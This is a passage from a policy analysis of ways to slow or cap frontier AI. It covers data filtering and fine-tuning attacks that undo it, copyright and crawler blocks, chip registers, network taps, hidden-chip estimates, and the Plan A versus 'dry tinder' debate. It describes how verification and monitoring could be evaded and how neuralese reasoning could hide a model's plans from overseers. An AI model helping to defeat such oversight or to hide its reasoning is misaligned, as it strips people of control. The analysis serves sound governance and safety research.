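A developer can also filter hazardous text out of its own training data, even if that text is already public. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two entries from a list of suspicious biological terms. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored some, which cut the removals there to about 5 percent. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

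The filtered models scored much lower on multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biological threats through related but harmless topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still resistant to this attack, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

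This is strong evidence that filtering would stop a casual attacker, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined one. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about nine hours. A group with a few dozen chips and more text could train the model much further than the test did. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with further training.

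Filtering and access controls support each other, because an attacker who wants to restore a skill the model lacks has to find the data that was filtered out. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling such data well would make it safer to release models openly. But developers filter only if they choose to or their government requires it, and anyone else can still train an unfiltered model on public text.

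### Copyright and crawler blocks

Copyright law could slow AI by making general training data expensive. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. That September, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 pirated books, roughly $3,000 each. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models.

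The $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid for pirating books was about 18 days' revenue at the rate it was earning by the spring of 2026. At the same price per book, and about 130,000 tokens a book, the 15 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3 would cost almost $350 billion, which would be prohibitive. Developers can avoid that price because, under the same ruling, they can buy a second-hand book for a few dollars, scan it and train on it. Other courts may decide differently, and a ruling binds only companies within the court's reach. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions for this kind of data analysis in their copyright laws.

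Websites can also refuse the programs, called crawlers, that collect text for AI developers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined about 14,000 sites that supply common training datasets. In the year to April 2024, sites changed their instructions to crawlers, putting off limits about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and 28 percent of the text from the most important and best-maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore these instructions, so in July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

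None of this removes text that developers have already collected. C4 dates from 2019, and anyone can still download it. Refusals therefore mostly affect recent text. Generated text can probably replace much of what is missing, except for news and other facts about the world.

Higher prices also affect developers unequally. The leading companies have large collections of text from earlier years, data from their own products and the money for licences, while universities and small companies depend on text they can get free. Copyright as a baseline cap is therefore more likely to widen the leaders' advantage than to slow them.

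### Bans on generated data and distillation

Of the rules considered here, a ban on training with AI-generated data comes closest to limiting what developers now depend on. AI Futures Project includes a narrow version in its compute-share proposal, which forbids companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Without these rules, a company could sell model access to a firm that uses it to generate training data, count this as serving a customer, and take the graded results back. Companies could still generate data with their allotted research compute.

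AI Futures Project thinks whistleblowers might be enough to expose violations if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors. It also warns that companies might generate large amounts of data before a full pause and store them for later. A rule that began with the pause would come too late to prevent this data overhang.

Distillation between companies is harder to stop. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan describes it as one way for Chinese laboratories to improve their models despite limited compute. American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using model outputs to build competing models, but a foreign developer has little reason to obey. A company can close suspicious accounts, but it can't retrieve the answers it has already given. If the stronger model is open-weight, a developer can run it on its own chips and generate as much text as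 it likes without anyone noticing.

A ban limited to American companies would still let foreign developers distil American models, though slower American progress would leave them with weaker models to copy.

### Orders to delete data and models

Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The following year, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data the company had illegally collected from children. Regulators can therefore impose such orders on companies they supervise, but these cases involved small, specialised systems that cost far less than a frontier model.

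A company ordered to delete a large language model could train a new one without the forbidden data. It would still have its methods and experimental results, which cost much more than the final training run. The order would be nearly useless against an open-weight model, because other people would still have copies. A company also can't reliably delete only what a model learned from certain data, because further training tends to bring suppressed knowledge back.

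### General capability and single skills

The evidence for withholding data is much stronger for a single dangerous skill than for general capability. Researchers removed particular data from the training sets of Evo 2, ESM3 and the filtered language models, and measured a loss of the corresponding skill. The case for limiting general capability relies on indirect estimates of how much AI progress comes from data. The language model filtering experiment is slight evidence against that case, because removing more than 8 percent of the documents had no measurable effect on general ability, although O'Brien and colleagues reused some of the remaining text to replace what they had removed.

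A general limit on data would probably also weaken over time. RAND's *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* identifies two key drivers of near-term progress. One is new ways of generating synthetic data, which would help developers replace the data they couldn't get. The other is model designs that learn more from the same amount of data.

Generating data requires chips. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, a third of what it takes to train a model of the same size on that token. Writing 15 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly more than the MIRI draft allows for a training run, but the draft's ceiling doesn't cover inference, so a developer could legally generate the data in a monitored data centre.

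## How limits could be enforced

To catch people who break limits on compute, inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification and suggests controlling where AI hardware goes, changing its design, or both. The table shows what inspectors could check at each stage and how developed the tools were by late 2026.

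| Stage | What inspectors could check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | How many AI chips leave each factory | Proposal |
| Sale | Who buys the chips | Exists for American exports; an international register is a proposal |
| Installation | Whether the chips reach a declared site | Satellites already reveal large sites; compulsory consolidation is a proposal |
| Use | Whether anyone is training a banned model | Network taps are prototypes; some chip functions exist; inference-only data centres are a proposal |
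| Resale | Whether the chips stay on the register | Exists for American re-exports; otherwise a proposal |
| Disposal | Whether anyone could repair and reuse the chips | Proposal |

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Under the draft agreement written for MIRI, inspectors would track AI chips and their high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Some factories also make smartphone chips, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell the two apart, because AI chips have far more of this memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. A precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh any vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them. Watching the gates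 would work less well for chips, because a van can hold hundreds of them and inspectors can tell little about a chip's speed from its appearance.

Some checks on sales already exist, such as American licence reviews for H200-class chips going to China, but they cover only exports. No international body keeps a list of where the world's AI chips are.

The MIRI draft would create such a register. Within 120 days, each country would have to list the location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers of all chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and then update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move or resell chips would need approval from the agreement's technical body, which would have to receive 14 days' notice and could send inspectors to watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, and nobody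 could salvage parts from it without permission. In principle, the accounts then have to balance:

*chips made = chips at declared sites + chips in transit + chips destroyed + chips in small clusters*

If they don't, some chips are missing. The last term is the hardest to measure, because under the draft countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips, and owners don't have to register them.

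### Finding chips already sold

A register of new chips would miss the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips would still matter even as new production outnumbers them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their plan starts with the largest clusters.

| Deadline | Clusters to find (H100-equivalents) | Most useful methods |
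|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | Compulsory reporting, satellite images, electricity use |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Sales records, interviews with people who build and maintain data centres |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | Inspections, sales records of start-ups and research organisations |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Payments to owners, undercover operations, monitoring of the black market |

On the first day, officials would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and its power lines are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a secret data centre.

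Small clusters are much harder to detect from their electricity use. A hundred H100s and their servers draw around 125 kilowatts, probably less than a large supermarket. To find clusters of this size, officials would collect several years of sales records from chip and server makers and compare them with what owners had declared. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into monitored sites.

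Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so most computing power could be monitored within days. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, but the agreement gives countries only 120 days to find them all. A country acting in good faith could therefore miss the deadline, and its rivals would have trouble telling whether it was late or cheating.

A country that suspected another of hiding chips could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country.

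But every member of the Executive Council must consent to an inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, because they go ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against them. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to run their own verification efforts, using their intelligence agencies and everything the technical body learns.

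### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared site would use tamper-proof cameras and measure the building's electricity use, heat and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already works this way. It monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Cameras and seals can show that nobody has removed any chips, but not what the chips are computing. Power and heat measurements give only clues about that.

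#### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later demand the original data for any moment and check that it matches the fingerprint.

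The next step is to rerun the work. If the operator says that a certain model gave a certain answer to a question, the same model should give the same answer again under the same conditions. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system of this kind that technicians could quickly add to existing data centres. The reruns would happen on computers with no outside connection, to keep commercial and military secrets from leaking.

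The auditor needs to rerun only a small random sample. If a fraction *f* of all jobs is checked and the operator has made false declarations about *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

*P = 1 − (1 − f)^k*

Checking one job in a thousand therefore exposes an operator with 3,000 false declarations about 95 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the taps capture all the traffic. A successful rerun also shows only that the operator ran the declared program, so someone still has to decide whether the program was allowed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the total amount of training a site did reveals too little to rule out secret AI development. Auditors therefore need detailed records to make that decision, which makes it harder to protect secrets.

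Ulyssean built physical prototypes of network taps in 2025, and Amodo did so in 2026, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for demonstrations and pilots, starting with inference. It isn't yet clear whether manufacturers can make enough taps that handle a data centre's traffic.

AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on similar technology, which should take one or two years to get ready, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. Under the MIRI draft, chips that inspectors couldn't adequately check would have to stay switched off until better methods were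 available.

#### Equipment for inference only

Another option is to make data centres unsuitable for training by limiting how fast their chips can exchange data. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to a model's parameters. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. The same connection could carry more than a million words of chatbot text every second.

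Slow cables and devices that limit data rates are ordinary products, but nobody has used them to enforce an AI treaty. Inspectors would need less access to secrets than they would with taps because, as MIRI points out, they measure only how much data passes and how fast. The limits would become less effective if researchers found ways to train with much less communication. Inspectors also couldn't use them to tell whether a model is answering customers' questions or doing AI research.

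Military and intelligence data centres pose a further difficulty. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks there, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. Without this concession, governments might reject the agreement, but their rivals would worry most about these sites.

### Functions built into chips

Chips could provide some of this information directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes functions that would report how much compute a job used, what data it involved and which training techniques the developer chose. Auditors could also test a model without seeing its parameters.

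Some of the components exist. An H100 can prove to a distant computer that it is genuine and has approved firmware, the basic software that controls it. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that helps data-centre owners monitor their chips, including where they are. But owners who want to hide chips can decline to install it. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government. They cite an estimate that developing functions that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years. More than a year after that estimate was made, they knew of no significant progress. Adding the functions to existing chips might take another one or two years.

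A remote off switch would go further. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in monitored data centres, and would use cruder switches until then. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep running. A country that left the agreement would then lose the use of its chips without having to hand them over. But a government that could stop its rival's data centres could also threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, and hackers might gain control of the switch.

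### Checking a ban on research

Enforcing the MIRI draft's ban on some AI research would rely more on people than on equipment. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, but its presence might discourage honest answers.

Whistleblowers could report violations anonymously, and employers couldn't enforce contracts that required silence. The draft offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers and their families. International nuclear safeguards don't explicitly protect informants in this way. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers but note that other countries might see this as rewarding people for betraying their own government.

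Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 87 percent with 200 participants and 5 percent with five. Real projects would probably keep secrets better than this, since governments can choose loyal staff and punish the families of those who report.

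Monitoring the few hundred researchers who matter most to today's frontier models may be feasible, but people outside that group could also make discoveries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, though far fewer have critical expertise. Several million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Inspectors can be more certain about chips than about research because they know roughly how many chips factories have made. Nobody knows how many discoveries researchers would normally make in a year, so a year without reported violations could mean that everyone obeyed the ban or that inspectors missed something. Checks on chips would therefore have to limit the damage from research that inspectors failed to detect.

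### What inspectors would miss

#### Hidden AI chips

*Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Chinese companies can use about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, by one estimate, and if 1.5 percent of those were missed, about 40,000 would stay hidden. In a well-run cluster, that many H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in about a year and reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 hours.

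The same hidden chips therefore matter much more under the MIRI agreement than under Plan A. Under Plan A, AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox say such a project couldn't keep pace with the monitored projects, which would continue to advance under a rising ceiling. Under the MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a secret project could pass every newly trained legal model in less than a day, though catching up with the best models from before the agreement would take much longer.

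The 98.5 percent figure is uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. If a tenth of them stayed hidden, they alone would make up more than 1.5 percent of China's compute. These chips will matter less by the late 2020s, when Plan A would begin, because they will be old and total compute will be much larger. AI Futures Project's range for the unmonitored share also includes much lower values, down to about 0.1 percent.

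Older chips are slower but not harmless. An A100, the model that preceded the H100, is about a third as fast, so more than 50 in one place would exceed the MIRI limit. Old chips eventually fail, but better algorithms can more than make up for the loss. If a fraction *d* of a hidden stock fails each year and algorithmic efficiency grows *r*-fold, its effective compute after *t* years is

*H × [(1 − d) × r]^t*

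where *H* is the original amount. With a tenth of the chips failing each year and efficiency tripling, effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year. For it to shrink, algorithms would have to improve by less than about 11 percent a year.

#### A falling ceiling

Regulators who keep lowering the training ceiling to offset better algorithms also have to look for smaller clusters. The table shows how many H100s could reach each ceiling in 100 days, again assuming a well-run cluster. The ceiling starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year.

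| Ceiling | Time since the start | H100s needed | How inspectors could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | None | 289 | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 years | 29 | The same methods, less reliably |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years | 3 | Probably not at all |

For comparison, matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s, which would be easy to find by satellite. Three H100s fit in a single server, and the MIRI draft would let people keep that many without telling anyone.

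Unless the research ban worked, AI inspectors would have to look for ever smaller amounts of compute, because research cuts the amount needed for a given capability to a third every year. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, and weapons research doesn't reduce that amount at anything like the same rate.

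#### Phones and personal computers

If AI chips became hard to get, someone might try to train AI on ordinary devices instead. AI Futures Project estimates that a single frontier training run would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's government might barely manage this but couldn't do it secretly. Linking scattered hardware is very inefficient. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

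But 0.1 percent of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the MIRI ceiling. If the 5 to 10 percent estimate refers to a run of roughly Grok 4's size, and the number of devices scales with compute, a run at the MIRI ceiling would need only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the world's phones and computers. Those devices, on the order of a million, would be far easier to overlook. Each further tenfold cut in the ceiling would reduce the number tenfold.

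Plan A includes a fallback in case production of consumer hardware seems likely to grow to about twice today's level. Governments could cap the number of consumer chips capable of AI training and let manufacturers trade quotas under the cap. Manufacturers could also redesign chips so that they couldn't train AI, and these chips could be exempt from the cap. According to Astral Codex Ten, production would reach twice today's level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, though an economic boom caused by AI could bring that forward.

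Restricting what a consumer chip can do is difficult. In 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards that were deliberately slow at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and by May 2022 independent programmers had removed the restriction. A fallback triggered only when production doubles could also come too late. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, about eight months of progress would have the same effect as doubling the world's consumer hardware, so the trigger would have to account for better algorithms.

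### Violations and countries that do not join

Under the MIRI draft, a member country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The United States and China could each veto measures against themselves.

Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. In 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after finding signs of undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

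Countries outside the agreement would be harder still to monitor. In a post on countries that don't join, MIRI warns that members could secretly move research there and that researchers might emigrate to escape the ban. Companies in those countries could also undercut members' companies, which might then lobby their own governments to leave the agreement.

About 18 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. A country with 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match Grok 4's training compute in about ten weeks. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with many chips join. Members could offer them access to monitored data centres, give technical help and pay part of the costs. The founding members would pay for much of the early monitoring, when the largest number of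 countries had yet to join.

#### Export denial

MIRI thinks other countries would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all refused to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment. Their existing chips would gradually wear out. Refusing exports would be much less effective against China, which has its own chip factories.

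This measure carries the least risk of war of those available. The target could still retaliate by withholding something that members need, as China did with rare earths. It might also put more effort into its own chip industry and look for smuggled chips. Members' citizens couldn't legally help with banned research abroad and might face arrest if they did.

#### Sanctions

Trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans put pressure on a country's whole economy. Such sanctions have had mixed results in nuclear disputes. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most sanctions, but sanctions on North Korea didn't stop it from building more weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage might accept very high economic costs, and it might hurry to finish building it before the sanctions took effect. Broad sanctions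 also harm civilians and can push a country closer to others outside the agreement.

#### Sabotage

The MIRI draft permits cyberattacks on projects that aim at superintelligence when other measures have failed. Its precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created together. Around 2010, it destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, which slowed the country's nuclear programme but didn't end it.

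Sabotage can be less visible than an air strike, but the target may blame the wrong country or retaliate with cyberattacks. Members' data centres would be obvious targets. An attack could also disrupt hospitals or banks that use the same site.

#### Force

As a last resort, a member could seize AI chips or bomb the site housing them. The draft requires the member to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The member could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it apparently could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's consent.

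Members promise not to retaliate against attacks that follow these rules, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and then at an American base in Qatar. A country with nuclear weapons could respond far more destructively, so threats of force would be most credible against weaker countries.

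An attack could also be a mistake. The draft requires credible evidence, but inspectors probably couldn't enter a data centre in a country outside the agreement, and satellite images can't show whether its chips are training a banned model or serving customers. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of faulty intelligence about weapons programmes.

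## Whether to hold back chips or algorithms

Governments that can't restrain both chips and algorithms, or that want AI to keep advancing slowly, have to decide which of the two may continue to grow. AI Futures Project would let the number of chips grow. Several critics think governments should hold back chips instead, because a large stock of them would make a collapse of the agreement much more dangerous.

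### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and three colleagues, describes a deal that the United States and China make just before AI can take over AI research. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo from the same month, he and his colleagues see a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt its plan, called Plan A, or something like it. Even with the plan in place, he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of a total catastrophe.

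The deal forbids intelligence explosions. From about 2030, most progress has to come from bigger training runs, while software advances slowly. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year through 2033 and then by 26 to 100 percent a year until 2040. In the mid-2030s, governments pause development once systems outperform the top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment research before anyone builds more capable ones.

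In the scenario, companies can still invent new training methods, but they have to publish them, along with nearly everything else that happens in their research data centres. The governments in the deal decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Companies would have less reason to pay for such research because competitors could copy anything useful, which AI Futures Project calls an advantage in the LessWrong discussion of the scenario. But publication alone might not slow research enough. A commenter from a podcast on which Dean appeared says Dean conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

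One participant in the discussion wants new methods shared only with researchers who have security clearances, instead of published. American and Chinese officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another participant points out that if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know it, and each could secretly use it. AI Futures Project replies that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was.

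#### Why AI Futures Project prefers more chips

Kokotajlo's main reason for holding back algorithms rather than chips is that governments can destroy a data centre, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new methods are riskier than larger versions of familiar models. The techniques that developers use to control AI could fail on a new design, and developers might not notice until it was too late.

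More compute would also let developers choose designs that are safer but less efficient. Today's reasoning models mostly work through problems in words that people can read, called a chain of thought. Future models might instead reason in internal numbers, called neuralese. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would make up the difference in about 17 months. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to accept a tenfold slowdown.

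Hidden projects are another reason to hold back algorithms rather than chips. AI Futures Project assumes that a covert Chinese project might have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research and development. The legal projects would then have 200 times as much research compute as the covert one. If they got 100 times as many chips and the covert project got no more, the ratio would be 20,000 to 1. Better algorithms would widen the gap less, because spies could steal them.

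A small project could still make an unexpected discovery. But a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that large efficiency gains that work with far less compute than frontier projects use have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them.

### The threat to destroy data centres

A deal that restrains the use of chips but lets them accumulate creates an overhang. To address this, AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China would each destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began if the deal broke down.

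Kokotajlo would make this possible in two ways. Chips belonging to the United States and China would each need regular codes from the other country to keep working. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, though the operators would presumably wreck their chips first to stop the other country from using them.

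Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile strike on Northern Virginia, which has many American data centres. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for other host countries, which might agree in exchange for money or a say in how AI develops. Mongolia would need new power stations, but AI Futures Project expects companies to build these alongside the data centres.

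Destroying the data centres would not be enough if their owner could quickly replace them, so Plan A also puts chip factories and robots in zones that the rival can easily destroy. Each country also keeps chips in storage beyond the rival's reach, about as many as it had before the deal. If the deal breaks down and the threat works as intended, both countries return to roughly the hardware they started with.

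### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson sets out the main case against this arrangement in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with flammable structures for studying the fire. His argument has three premises:

1. The world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.
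2. Every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
3. The deal collapses, and nobody destroys the new data centres in time.

A collapse of the deal in 2033 would then lead to an intelligence explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one without the deal. By 2040 the factor would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

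The first two premises rest on AI Futures Project's numbers. Compute in the scenario grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or 126-fold over the three years. Growth after that is less certain, and the scenario's range for the total increase by 2040 is about 2,500-fold to 40,000-fold. Under the same fivefold rule, these increases correspond to speed-ups of about 240-fold and 1,600-fold.

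The fivefold rule itself matters more. It amounts to

*speed-up = k^a*

where *k* is the increase in compute and *a* is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7. In Gan's model of a pause, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so *a* is 0.5. The table shows how much the exponent matters, using Davidson's rounded growth figures and an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal.

| Exponent *a* | Speed-up in 2033 | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Length of the explosion in 2040 |
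|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 0.5 | 10 | 37 days | 100 | 4 days |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 months | 6.3 | 2 months |

The shortest times are hard to believe, because some steps take a fixed amount of calendar time. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips let a laboratory run more such experiments at once but don't shorten the week. Kokotajlo uses a milder example, in which developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. But Davidson's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a month would leave governments very little time to understand what was happening and agree on a response.

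Algorithms would accumulate too. A company that broke the deal could quickly adopt every method that governments had banned, because its competitors would have had to publish them. So although Plan A's limit on software delays the use of dangerous methods, it is less protective than it seems.

Davidson also worries that the number of companies and countries with enough compute to start an intelligence explosion would grow throughout the 2030s, from only a few early in the deal. Any of them might gain a decisive military advantage within a week, so each would have a reason to break the deal before somebody else did.

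### Whether the threat would work

AI Futures Project knew about the problem because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. The threat of destruction is meant to solve it. Davidson doubts that the two governments could detect a violation and respond fast enough, and above all that they would want to.

#### Detecting a violation

If an intelligence explosion takes only days or weeks, inspectors have to notice it almost immediately. A country that planned to cheat would first try to undermine the verification system, perhaps by having millions of expert-level AIs search it for weaknesses. It would also continually copy its best models and methods somewhere safe, so that even if it lost its data centres, it would start the next race ahead. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for such weaknesses, but people trying to strengthen the verification system have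 to look for them too.

Kokotajlo proposes that research data centres post logs of their work on a public website as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can check it at once. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a company free to misbehave until the next visit. Public logs would work well against a company that underestimated the danger of its own research, but less well against a government that falsified them. Catching such a government would depend on network taps and other tools that are still prototypes.

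#### Responding in time

A few days' delay in responding could be just as harmful. The violator might have secretly disabled the off switches in its chips, and it could fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would therefore keep American forces out of the country that hosts American data centres, and apply the same rule to other countries.

If a third power such as Europe caught up, it might have to place some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, so it would have to rely on China for part of its security. China and Europe could also start an intelligence explosion together.

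#### Deciding to do it

Davidson worries most about whether countries would be willing to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to strike back. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the same expectation protects the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centres would mean losing its own. It could instead leave all the data centres intact and join the race.

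Destroying the data centres wouldn't help China win that race either. The United States would probably have saved its new methods, and China would fall from about half of America's compute to about a tenth, because it has fewer chips in storage. By the late 2030s, much of both economies would run on the AI systems, factories and robots that the two governments had promised to destroy. Nvidia persuaded the American government to loosen export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects far stronger lobbying against destroying most of the physical economy.

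He suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres after a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and thinks it should be. If destruction cost little, governments might threaten it in an ordinary trade dispute. They should be willing to do it only to prevent something worse, and use diplomacy or tariffs against lesser dangers. He admits that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president supports companies that claim to have a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries have doubts but don't want to ruin their economies over something they think will probably turn out fine, so the United States goes ahead.

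Kokotajlo considers even this outcome much better than the present path, because the world would have had several more years to study AI and the other governments would have stepped in if they had thought the risk high enough. But this assumes they judge the risk correctly, and he says his biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He is also comparing this outcome with having no deal, which doesn't address Davidson's point that a deal with fewer chips might fail more safely.

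### Letting software advance instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better software. If this deal collapsed, developers would need years to build more hardware, which might give governments time to negotiate a new agreement.

This route has two large drawbacks. Developers wouldn't have enough compute for much bigger models with readable reasoning, so they would probably turn to neuralese sooner, and researchers would then find it harder to check what a model was planning. Davidson calls this "a big deal". He argues that people will have to make neuralese systems safe eventually, and that under his plan they would do it with help from readable models. But with less compute, those models would be less capable than the ones available under Plan A.

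The other drawback is that a covert project can steal an algorithm that makes its own chips more useful more easily than it can steal a million chips. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work well only at large scale. Legal developers could also design their chips and software for each other, so that stolen software ran badly on a covert project's hardware. These measures would rule out some of the most efficient methods, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

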